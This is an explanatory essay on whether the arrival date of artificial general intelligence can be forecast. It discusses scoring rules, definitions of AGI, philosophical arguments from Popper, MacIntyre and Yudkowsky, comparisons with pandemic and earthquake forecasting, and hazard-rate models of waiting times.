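# Can AI timelines be forecast before the final steps are visible?

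## What does it mean to forecast a date for an AI breakthrough?

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers give these forecasts in surveys, amateurs and professionals on forecasting websites, and the heads of AI companies in interviews. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a shift in forecast dates over about five years, from the middle of the century towards the 2030s. However, the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite still has a median of 2047.

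Some people think nobody can date an AI breakthrough before the route to it is visible, meaning that someone can name the remaining technical steps and estimate the work in each. On this view, AGI is like the next pandemic, in that a person can be confident it will come and still have no idea of the year. Others reply that trends, expert opinion and the history of inventions narrow the range of likely dates long before the last steps are visible. The two sides disagree partly because they use the word "forecast" for several different activities.

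### Dates, distributions and benchmark scores

The simplest forecast names a date. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Such a forecast is easy to score once the event has happened. *SocietyBench* (2026), a test of AI systems as forecasters, counts the days between the predicted date and the real one. But a date alone doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. Someone nearly certain of 2030 and someone who wouldn't be surprised by 2060 may both answer "2030".

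A probability distribution fixes this by spreading the probability over many possible dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon, publishes his. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced one version in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he thought arrival was as likely as not, was 2030. It was later than the most likely year because so much of the probability lay in a long tail of late dates. His 80% interval ran from 2027, by which he gave a 10% chance of arrival, to some point after 2050, by which he gave a 90% chance.

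All of those numbers describe the same forecast, and a reader who hears only one of them will probably misread it. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Distributions also go out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, put the chance of AI that outperforms experts before 2028 at 35% to 65% that November, largely because an outside evaluator reported that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed.

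The remaining kind of forecast concerns measured progress, typically the score that AI systems will reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing them. During 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, to reach 96.5 before 2027, with a range of only 94.4 to 98.3. On the same page, their median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Both ranges run from the 25% point to the 75% point, according to the labels on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Because the puzzle forecast has a defined measure and a deadline, the forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could likewise grade the scenario's first-year numbers while its central event was still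 in the future. They put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. A benchmark forecast can help date AGI only if someone also argues that a given score means AGI is near.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecaster as calibrated if the events she gives a probability *p* happen with frequency *p*. For example, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely should occur. Sharpness is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) points out that sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

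Take ten days, three of them rainy. One forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Another announces 0% on six days, which stay dry, and 75% on the other four, three of which bring rain. Both are calibrated, but only the second is any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. (Ten days is far too short a run to establish calibration in practice.)

The Brier score measures the difference. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always answers 30% scores 0.49 on each rainy day and 0.09 on each dry one, an average of 0.21. The sharper forecaster scores 0 on six days, 0.0625 on each of the three rainy days and 0.5625 on the one false alarm, an average of 0.075.

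For a forecast spread over dates, the logarithmic score is more natural. Gneiting (2004), in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*, credits it to I. J. Good and gives it as minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome. With whole years, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the year the event occurred. Suppose an invention will arrive within a twenty-year span that includes 2030. Ann gives every year 5%. Ben gives 2030 40% and divides the rest equally among the other nineteen years. If the invention arrives in 2030, Ben's penalty is 0.92 and Ann's is 3.00. If it arrives in any other year, Ben's penalty is 3.46 and Ann's is still 3.00. Ben's expected penalty is therefore lower than Ann's only if the real chance of 2030 is above about 18%. A forecast that names only 2030, taken literally, gives that year 100%,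 so its penalty is zero if the invention arrives then and infinite if it doesn't.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected Brier penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

### What has to arrive

A forecast can't be scored unless people agree on what would count as the event. Sarma and colleagues use AGI for systems that, in many different fields, do most of the work people are paid for at least as well as people do it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in the big surveys of AI researchers, sets a higher bar, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical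 human, and the RAND review switches between the two definitions. Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the world are on the scale of an industrial revolution, regardless of how it scores on tests of ability.

| Target | What has to happen | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
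| "General AI" on Metaculus | One system passes a fixed list of tests | Median April 2030 | Metaculus, late 2026 |
| Transformative AI, in Ord's version | AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and could take over the world if its goals were wrong | Median 2038 | Forethought, 2026 |
| HLMI | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | Survey of 2023, in Sarma and colleagues |
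| Full automation of labor | Machines can take over every occupation | Median 2116 | Same survey |

The dates in the two bottom rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart, though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes time for the economy to adopt the machines, but they also list the gap as an effect of wording. They distinguish three moments that forecasters conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when companies put it into wide use; and when it begins to change the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

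Even a clear concept may have no exact point at which it starts to apply. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see from below and reasonably prepare for, but which thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally it had. AGI Society objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. A prediction of AGI in 2026 was therefore correct according to Huang but had not yet come true on Metaculus, where the question was still open that November.

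The meaning of AGI has remained vague even when money depends on it. Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. According to Huxiu's *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the companies replaced that trigger in April 2026 with fixed dates of 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models.

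One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it. Metaculus tries to make forecasts about AGI just as clear to settle. A copy of its rules on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges work hard to identify the machine. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly turns Anthropic's loose description of "powerful AI" into something that events could prove true or false. But tests this precise may not measure what people cared about. A system could pass every item on Metaculus's list without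 changing the economy much, or fail one and still upend the economy.

### Forecasts without outcomes

Even with a precisely worded question, AGI forecasters have no track record. Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so there are no forecasts with a known outcome. Forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, exact questions may not be well calibrated on a long-term, vague one. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal because it appears across several methods, but they give predictions of a specific year a low rating.

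Forecasts of AGI can be partly scored before it arrives, but until then only forecasts of early dates can be marked down. If 2028 begins without expert-beating AI, everyone who gave a high chance of it by then scores badly, while a forecaster who named 2100 can't be marked down for decades unless AGI arrives early. Even once AGI arrives, one event can't show whether someone who gave the right year a 10% chance was as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Evidence about calibration therefore has to come from older inventions, mathematical problems that AI has solved, and short-range forecasts of AI progress.

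### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that forecasts of a breakthrough's timing carry no information before the route to it is visible. If so, experts' forecasts made before that point will score no better, across many breakthroughs, than a fair baseline, which is a probability distribution based only on how often similar events have happened in the past. Cases in which leading experts thought an invention was decades away just before it appeared would support the claim. A method that repeatedly beat the baseline before the route was visible would refute it, though one lucky date would not. Whoever runs the test must judge whether the route was visible by what people knew at the time. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can dismiss every successful forecast by deciding afterwards that the route must have been visible.

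The moderate version allows broad probabilities but rules out narrow dates. It would gain support if wide intervals contained the outcome about as often as forecasters claimed and narrow ones missed much more often than claimed. It would fail if wide intervals did no better than the baseline, which would support the strong version, or if narrow intervals proved calibrated on breakthroughs whose routes nobody could yet see. Containing the outcome is not enough, since a thousand-year interval would contain nearly any outcome. Ord defends broad forecasts of this kind, but whether they are narrow enough to be useful is a separate question.

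The weak version says that people can forecast dates but usually get them wrong. How large an error counts as wrong depends on how far ahead the forecast was made. An error of three years is excellent in a forecast made thirty years ahead but poor in one made two years ahead. A record of mostly missed dates would support the weak version if the breakthroughs that experts expected sooner did tend to come sooner. Frequent hits would count against it, and so would errors with no pattern. Sceptics most often cite a long list of failed predictions, which fits all three versions equally well.

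## Why might the date be unknowable until the route is clear?

Some philosophers think that nobody can predict discoveries at all, which would make even a broad AI forecast worthless. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that experts can't tell how close they are because a problem feels about equally hard until shortly before someone solves it. Both arguments assume that the date depends mainly on insights nobody has had yet.

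### Predicting knowledge before it exists

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, meaning theories such as Marx's that claim to find the laws of history and predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
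2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the knowledge of his own day and couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food.

Popper found the premise about scientific knowledge convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery today would already have made it.

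Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point in *After Virtue* with the example of the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the predictor has to describe a hub, spokes and a rim, and by doing so invents it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists such conceptual innovation as one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are that people can't foresee all their own choices, that they react to each other like players in a game, and that small accidents can have large effects.

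The physicist David Deutsch makes a related distinction between prediction and prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, as the date of an eclipse follows from the theory of planetary motion. A prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Deutsch counts most long-range forecasts about civilization as prophecy because they depend on knowledge that people have yet to create. He goes further than Popper's preface by arguing that people who don't know the possible outcomes can't know their probabilities either.

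### From an unknown method to an unknown date

Popper and MacIntyre were writing about what people will discover, and a timeline forecast is about when. To turn their argument against AI timelines, someone has to add a premise:

1. AGI requires ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can know the content of an idea before someone has it.
3. To forecast when AGI will arrive, a person must know the content of the missing ideas.
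4. Therefore, nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI needs new ideas. If it does, nobody can know those ideas before someone has them, almost by definition, but it may still be possible to forecast when they will arrive. A life insurer doesn't know what a particular forty-year-old will die of but can still give a useful probability that she will reach seventy. Similarly, some Metaculus users expected the best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to fall within a range of about four points without knowing how the winning system would work.

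Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, says in a passage reproduced by Quotewise that knowing about a future technology "would almost automatically allow us to start developing those technologies right away". If he is right, anyone who knows what the technology involves will soon have a fair idea of when it will arrive. But someone who doesn't know what it involves might still know something about the date.

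A better defence is that the insurer has data on millions of earlier deaths, and the Metaculus users had a run of earlier scores. Surprises average out over many similar cases. AGI would happen once, perhaps because of one particular idea, and there are no earlier AGIs from which to calculate a rate. The defender can then say that forecasters need a visible route only in the sense of knowing roughly how many ideas are missing and how hard each is to find, not what the ideas are. This premise is more plausible, but it is a claim about the available evidence, and someone could refute it by finding other evidence that predicts dates.

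Popper also claimed to have a formal proof, published much later in *The Open Universe*, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, accepts as reasonable the claim that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. But a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 isn't claiming certainty. Popper himself was willing to give probabilities to events that nobody could predict individually, such as coin tosses. In his theory of probability, as Maynard Smith describes it, a penny has a propensity of one-half to land heads, which is a property like its mass.

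The odds in AI research are less stable than those of a coin toss, since each discovery changes the odds of the next. This should make distant forecasts less reliable than near ones. On McDonough's reading of Popper, an economist might predict the effect of a tax cut over the next few years with some confidence, but not over the next fifty. Popper also allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. "AGI by 2035 if investment keeps growing at its present rate" is closer to what he permitted than "AGI by 2035", though it still depends on discoveries.

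### Does the argument prove too much?

Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that if MacIntyre was right, there could be no social science at all. A similar problem arises for AI, because the Stone Age predictor couldn't say that the wheel would come, let alone when. If the wheel example shows that AGI can't be dated, it also seems to show that nobody can be confident AGI will arrive, yet many people who think it can't be dated are confident that it will.

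Forecasters can escape MacIntyre's argument by separating what a machine does from how it works. Describing a wheel more or less amounts to designing one, but people described flying machines for centuries without being able to build them, and "a machine that does every cognitive task as well as a person" contains no hint of a design. The argument therefore applies to the unknown steps towards AGI, but people can still predict that someone will build it.

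It is hard to argue that the date of AGI is unknowable and still hold firm opinions about it. In an online debate in 2025, a sceptic argued that large language models would not lead to AGI, that a new approach would have to replace them, and that nobody could know how long it would take to discover. The sceptic cited Deutsch and called it nearly pointless to guess probabilities about the content of new science. Yet the sceptic also put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and thought that even if someone found a new approach soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from first conception to AGI in that time.

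A critic replied that "nobody can know" is no reason to believe "almost certainly not within seven years". He pointed out that the approach behind today's language models was little more than a paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later models built on it were solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new approach would take seven years or less, and adjusting if there was a reason to.

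The sceptic answered that about forty years had passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and its big success in image recognition. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, had also said that his own plan for human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. But the sceptic conceded that the low estimate was based on intuition.

I think the critic is right that not knowing the date can't justify confidence that it is far off. But the critic's even odds have little more support. The interval is four decades if measured from backpropagation and seven years if measured from the first GPT paper, and neither interval ended in AGI.

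The philosophical argument supports the strong version of the claim only if we assume that a forecaster must know the missing ideas. Without that assumption, it supports the moderate version, that we should distrust narrow date forecasts made far in advance.

### "I don't see how to do it"

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out his case in a 2017 essay. It relies on how experts form their opinions:

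1. Until experts can see the route, they judge the distance to a breakthrough by how hard the problem feels.
2. The problem feels about equally hard two years and fifty years before success.
3. Therefore, their judgement can't distinguish a breakthrough two years away from one fifty years away.

Yudkowsky's main historical examples are Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who both doubted that success was near a few years before they achieved it. He argues that people who don't see how to do something will guess "fifty years" whether it is decades away or only a few years away. The guess is sometimes right, since people also called powered flight decades away when it was.

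Suppose a forecaster thinks a breakthrough is equally likely to be two years or fifty years away, and then a leading expert tells her he doesn't see how to do it. If 95% of experts would say so in either case, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. If 95% would say so fifty years ahead but only 60% two years ahead, the chance that it is fifty years away rises to 61% (95 ÷ 155). If only 5% would say so two years ahead, it rises to 95%. How much she learns from the remark therefore depends on how early experts begin to see the route, which is a question for the historical record. Even if she learns nothing from it, she still has other evidence, such as how long similar inventions took.

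Yudkowsky adds that experts judge difficulty by today's tools. He asked people how long it takes before one computer science graduate can reproduce a given kind of neural network result in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Frontier researchers don't notice their own work getting easier, because employers pay them to do whatever is still difficult. The sceptic in the 2025 debate may have made this mistake. One piece of evidence offered there was that the best AI systems scored under 30% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A year later, Metaculus users expected a score of about 96%.

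He also describes a conference panel where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and another named Winograd schemas, sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Systems then got 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years. Within months, a paper reported results of up to 70%.

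The panel's hesitation is better evidence against precise forecasts than against broad ones. Yudkowsky had asked for the *least* impressive thing they thought impossible within two years, and to answer that, they had to know exactly where the limit of AI would lie. Someone sure that AGI was more than ten years away could name AGI as impossible within two years and still not know where that limit was. The anecdote therefore doesn't quite establish Yudkowsky's conclusion that the panel's confidence about AGI had no model of progress behind it.

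Milestones aren't enough to determine the date either. When a computer beats the world chess champion, observers learn partly that AI has improved and partly that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 mostly showed the latter, because its methods were hard to apply to anything else. AlphaGo's success at Go looked to him more like progress towards general methods. But he couldn't estimate from it how many years remained, because nobody has observed how long other planets took to get from Go champions to AGI.

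The essay is best known for a different claim, that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI. In experiments that began in 1968, psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a real fire alarm works by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave, and that no sign of approaching AGI will do this. If he is right, the public won't agree that AGI is close before it arrives. A forecaster could still have good probabilities that hardly anyone else accepted.

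Yudkowsky says that confident predictions of dates are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", and that the best forecasters probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along. This is mostly the moderate version of the claim. Some of his wording is stronger, but he also grants that rising funding would suggest shorter timelines and a collapse in enthusiasm longer ones. If such signs are at all informative before the route is visible, the strong version is false.

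### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a shorter argument in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish easy calls, which can include whether a technology is possible and will matter, from hard calls, such as the year it will arrive. They write that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

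They add that not knowing the date is no reason to think it distant. AGI might take another ten years, they say, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They point to Metaculus, where the median date for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The expected wait therefore fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. That is a problem for anyone who had planned around 2049, but it is weaker evidence against the whole forecast, because a wide enough distribution in 2021 could have given the early 2030s a fair probability.

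Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports the moderate version, since they say only that they don't know exactly when dangerous AI will come. Szilard couldn't name 1945 in advance, but he may still have had some idea whether a bomb was five years away or a hundred.

Easy calls don't give a date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963) describes a Marxist theorist who held that Marxism could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because it offered no knowledge of the "velocity of the social processes". Anyone who makes such a prediction can answer every year of failure with "not yet". Similarly, McDonough reports that Popper's main complaint about Marxists was that they made up new assumptions to rescue the theory when their predictions failed. An easy call about AGI therefore needs support other than waiting, such as an argument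 that nothing in physics prevents AGI. Its defenders should also be able to say what would change their minds.

### Missing insight or accumulated effort?

It is hard to see how anyone could forecast when AI will arrive if that depends on one missing insight, but if it depends on accumulated effort, such as better tools, more researchers and more money, forecasters have something to measure. MacIntyre's own example, the wheel, supports the insight view less than it seems to, because having the idea did not always lead to wheeled transport. According to SIT's *The Wheel*, children in ancient Mexico played with wheeled toy dogs, but adults never built carts because they had no domestic animals to pull them.

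*Progress with AI* (2010) recounts a comparison by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave, meant to show how much improved algorithms can contribute alongside better machines. A 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 algorithm would need ten years to factor a 75-digit number. The post concludes that unknown software breakthroughs could make forecasts based on hardware too late as easily as too early.

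But insights also depend on effort, as Yudkowsky's point about tools implies. If work that is barely possible today regularly becomes easy in about five years, someone can forecast that change without knowing what the new tools will be. The critic in the 2025 debate argued that a new approach to AI could now develop faster than language models did, because researchers have far more computing power and better software than in 2018. The sceptic doubted that tools built for the present approach would help a different one. General tools for running large computations probably would help a different approach, but tools designed for today's neural networks might not.

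The number of missing insights also affects how precisely a breakthrough can be dated. Suppose the insights have to come one after another, and each takes two years on average but is equally likely to come at any moment. With one insight to go, the average wait is two years and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also two years. With 25 to go, the average is 50 years and the standard deviation is 10. For *k* insights, the average is 2*k* years and the standard deviation is 2√*k*, so the spread becomes a smaller fraction of the average wait as *k* grows. A breakthrough that needs many small ideas can therefore be easier to date, in proportion to the wait, than one that needs a single idea.

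This helps only a forecaster who knows *k*. If she can't tell whether five insights are missing or 25, her average wait could be anywhere from 10 to 50 years, and that uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty from luck in finding each one. Yudkowsky expects people to remain in this position until very near the end, because after each breakthrough they still won't know how many more they need. This is the strongest part of his argument, and to overcome it a forecaster would have to estimate the remaining work indirectly, from the history of similar problems or from a trend that has tracked progress well.

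Even a visible route wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Three of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability have nothing to do with missing ideas. Companies can change their plans, rivals can react, and accidents can delay a project whose every step is known. Forecasts can also alter the events they describe. McDonough observes that capitalists could read Marx, learn about capitalism's weaknesses and act to prevent the revolution he predicted. Similarly, a widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 could attract investment that speeds it up or persuade governments to slow it down.

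## Can an event be nearly certain while its date stays unknown?

People who expect AGI but refuse to date it often compare it to the next pandemic. In the interview *Will the next pandemic be caused by coronavirus again?*, the virologist George Fu Gao said that it "will definitely come" but might arrive tomorrow or after his death. Both can be true, because an event can be nearly certain over a century and unlikely in any particular year. But epidemiologists who can't date the next pandemic still publish fairly detailed probabilities. The comparison therefore supports distrusting narrow dates much better than it supports the stronger claim that forecasts carry no information.

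### What epidemiologists can forecast

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a record of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. They then estimated how quickly epidemics become rarer as intensity rises, using only the 395 epidemics up to 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many of the later ones. Finally, they combined this estimate with the number of epidemics that break out each year. At the 2000–2019 rate of outbreaks, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once every 59 years. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* gives the risk as 2% a year.

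Without lockdowns and contact tracing, COVID-19 might have been eight times as deadly in some countries. A pandemic that deadly should occur about once every 209 years. If that rate holds, someone who lives to 100 has a 38% chance of seeing one. For the once-in-59-years pandemic, the chance is 82%.

The rate changes over time, though. The number of epidemics per year has varied ninefold since 1600. According to Marani and colleagues' model, a pandemic like the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event when it struck and is a once-in-400-years event today. They think environmental change could triple the present risk within decades. The rate also depends on which events are counted, so anyone who wants a base rate for pandemics has to choose among several. *Pandemic COVID-19 Joins History's Pandemic Legion* counts one influenza pandemic every 32 years since 1700, or about 3% a year. *Global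 health 2050* puts the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people by 2035 at more than one in three, or nearly 4% a year.

Nobody has managed to say in advance when and where a particular pandemic would start, and Geoghegan and Holmes (2017), in *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise*, doubt that anyone will. They guess that animals, plants and other complex organisms carry about 87 million species of virus, of which biologists have classified a few thousand. Researchers had mapped "hotspots" where new diseases seemed likely to emerge, with Mexico and Saudi Arabia marked as cold spots. Then the 2009 influenza virus emerged in Mexican pigs, and the MERS coronavirus emerged in Saudi Arabia in 2012. Geoghegan and Holmes add that machine learning needs a great deal of data even to predict common events, and new pandemics are rare. They recommend watching for infections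 where people and animals meet, instead of trying to predict which virus will be next.

Some people still think pandemic prediction is worth pursuing. *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects* calls the 2018 slogan "Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction" outdated, and points out that the American National Science Foundation began funding research on pandemic prediction in 2021. The funding is evidence of interest in prediction, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded at it.

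Marani and colleagues could estimate the rate of epidemics without knowing which virus would come next, much as a life insurer can estimate death rates without knowing what each customer will die of.

Seismologists distinguish probabilities from predictions. In *Can you predict earthquakes?*, the United States Geological Survey (USGS) says that a prediction must give the date and time, the location and the magnitude, and that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. It also warns about predictions so general that some earthquake will always fit them, such as a magnitude 4 somewhere in the United States within 30 days. USGS does publish the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years. Caltech explains that seismologists can calculate such probabilities from the average rate of past earthquakes. Someone can likewise reasonably give a 40%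 chance of AGI by 2035 without predicting the year it will arrive.

### A constant hazard

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 2% a year and never changes. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.98, through two years 0.98 × 0.98, and through *n* years 0.98ⁿ. For 50 years this comes to 0.364, so the event has about a 64% chance of happening within that time, and about a 98% chance within 200 years.

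The median wait is about 34 years, the *n* for which 0.98ⁿ equals 0.5. The chance that the event has happened reaches 10% after about 5 years and 90% after about 114. So the 80% interval is more than a century wide, even though the forecaster knows the 2% annual hazard exactly. The average wait is 50 years, longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up.

The most likely single year for the event is the next one, with a 2% chance. Each later year is less likely, because the event can only happen then if it hasn't happened already. Anyone who names a year will therefore be wrong at least 98% of the time. Even the most likely decade, the next ten years, has only an 18% chance. If the hazard is constant, further study won't improve these odds.

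One forecaster can still do better than another when neither can name the year. If the hazard is 2% a year, a forecaster who knows this has an average penalty of 4.9 under the logarithmic score, while one who thinks it is 10% has an average penalty of 7.5. The first forecaster would also be much more useful to an insurer.

### Why a sound forecast can keep receding

One reply to Yudkowsky's 2017 essay used the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, which takes 20 rolls on average. If the first ten rolls fail, the expected number of remaining rolls is still 20, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. It is also 20 just before the roll that produces the 1. The roller can work out in advance that her last forecast will be far too long, but she can't correct it.

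Her forecast of the finishing roll gets later with almost every throw, which resembles the complaint that AGI is always twenty years away. Before the first throw she expects to finish on roll 20, after one failure on roll 21, and after ten failures on roll 30. The forecast is still unbiased, because each throw has a 95% chance of making it one roll later and a 5% chance of making it 19 rolls earlier, when the 1 appears. These changes cancel out exactly on average (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19), so the forecast only looks biased to someone who stops watching before the end.

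Something similar has happened in San Francisco. USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) gave a 70% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Bay region before 2030. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gave 72% before 2043. In September 2026, the agency raised its estimate to 74% for the next thirty years, as White (2026) reported in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing*. The window has moved by more than a quarter of a century and the earthquake still hasn't come. The seismologist Lucy Jones told White that it "could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow". If the 1999 figure meant a constant hazard of about 4% a year, the chance of a quiet spell this long was about one in three, so the spell is only weak evidence against the forecast. It would be stronger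 evidence against a forecast of 95%.

This doesn't justify every forecast whose date keeps moving back. Someone who always gives a median of 20 years should expect only about a 9% chance that 70 years pass without the event. If that happens, the forecaster may have been unlucky, but it is more tempting to conclude that the median was too short.

The die also has a known number of sides, while a forecaster may not know an event's yearly chance. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be 4% or 0.4%, which gives an overall chance of 2.2% for the first year. If 50 years pass without the event, the probability she assigns to the higher rate falls from 50% to about 14%, and her chance for the next year falls to 0.9%. The true rate hasn't changed, but she now has evidence that it is probably the lower one, so her expected wait has grown.

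The forecast date doesn't come closer before the event in either case. But the Metaculus forecast dates for general AI did come closer between 2021 and 2023, so those forecasters can't have been treating AGI like the roll of a die. They were reacting to news about AI systems, and either the news was evidence about the date or they overreacted to it.

### When the hazard rises

If the hazard instead starts at 1% a year and doubles every three years, it reaches 2% after three years, 4% after six and 16% after twelve. The starting risk is half that of the constant example, but the forecast is far narrower. The median wait is about 12 years, and the 80% interval runs from about 5 to about 17 years.

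To get these numbers, add up the hazard over time. If the rise is smooth, the total after *t* years is

*H*(*t*) = 0.01 × (3 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*t*/3) − 1)

and the chance that the event still hasn't happened is e^(−*H*(*t*)). The median is the time at which *H* reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The 10% and 90% points are the times at which it reaches 0.105 and 2.30. The interval is narrow because the early years carry little risk and the later years carry so much that few waits survive them.

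A forecast of this kind also recedes much less:

| Years without the event | Median date if the hazard stays at 2% | Median date if it starts at 1% and doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 34 | Year 12 |
| 6 | Year 40 | Year 13 |
| 12 | Year 46 | Year 15 |

A forecaster who has no idea how the invention will work can still give a useful date if she knows how fast the hazard is rising. She needs only a rough estimate of its starting level. If the hazard starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the median moves from about year 12 to year 22. With a constant hazard, the same tenfold error would move the median from 34 years to almost 350.

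But she does need to know how fast the hazard rises. If it doubles every year, the median is under 6 years, and if it doubles every ten years, the median is about 25. A forecaster who finds doubling times of one, three and ten years equally plausible has an 80% interval of about 4 to 32 years, more than twice as wide as before. The forecast also depends on the rise continuing. If the money runs out after nine years and the hazard stays at 8%, the median is only about two years later, but the 90% point moves from year 17 to year 34.

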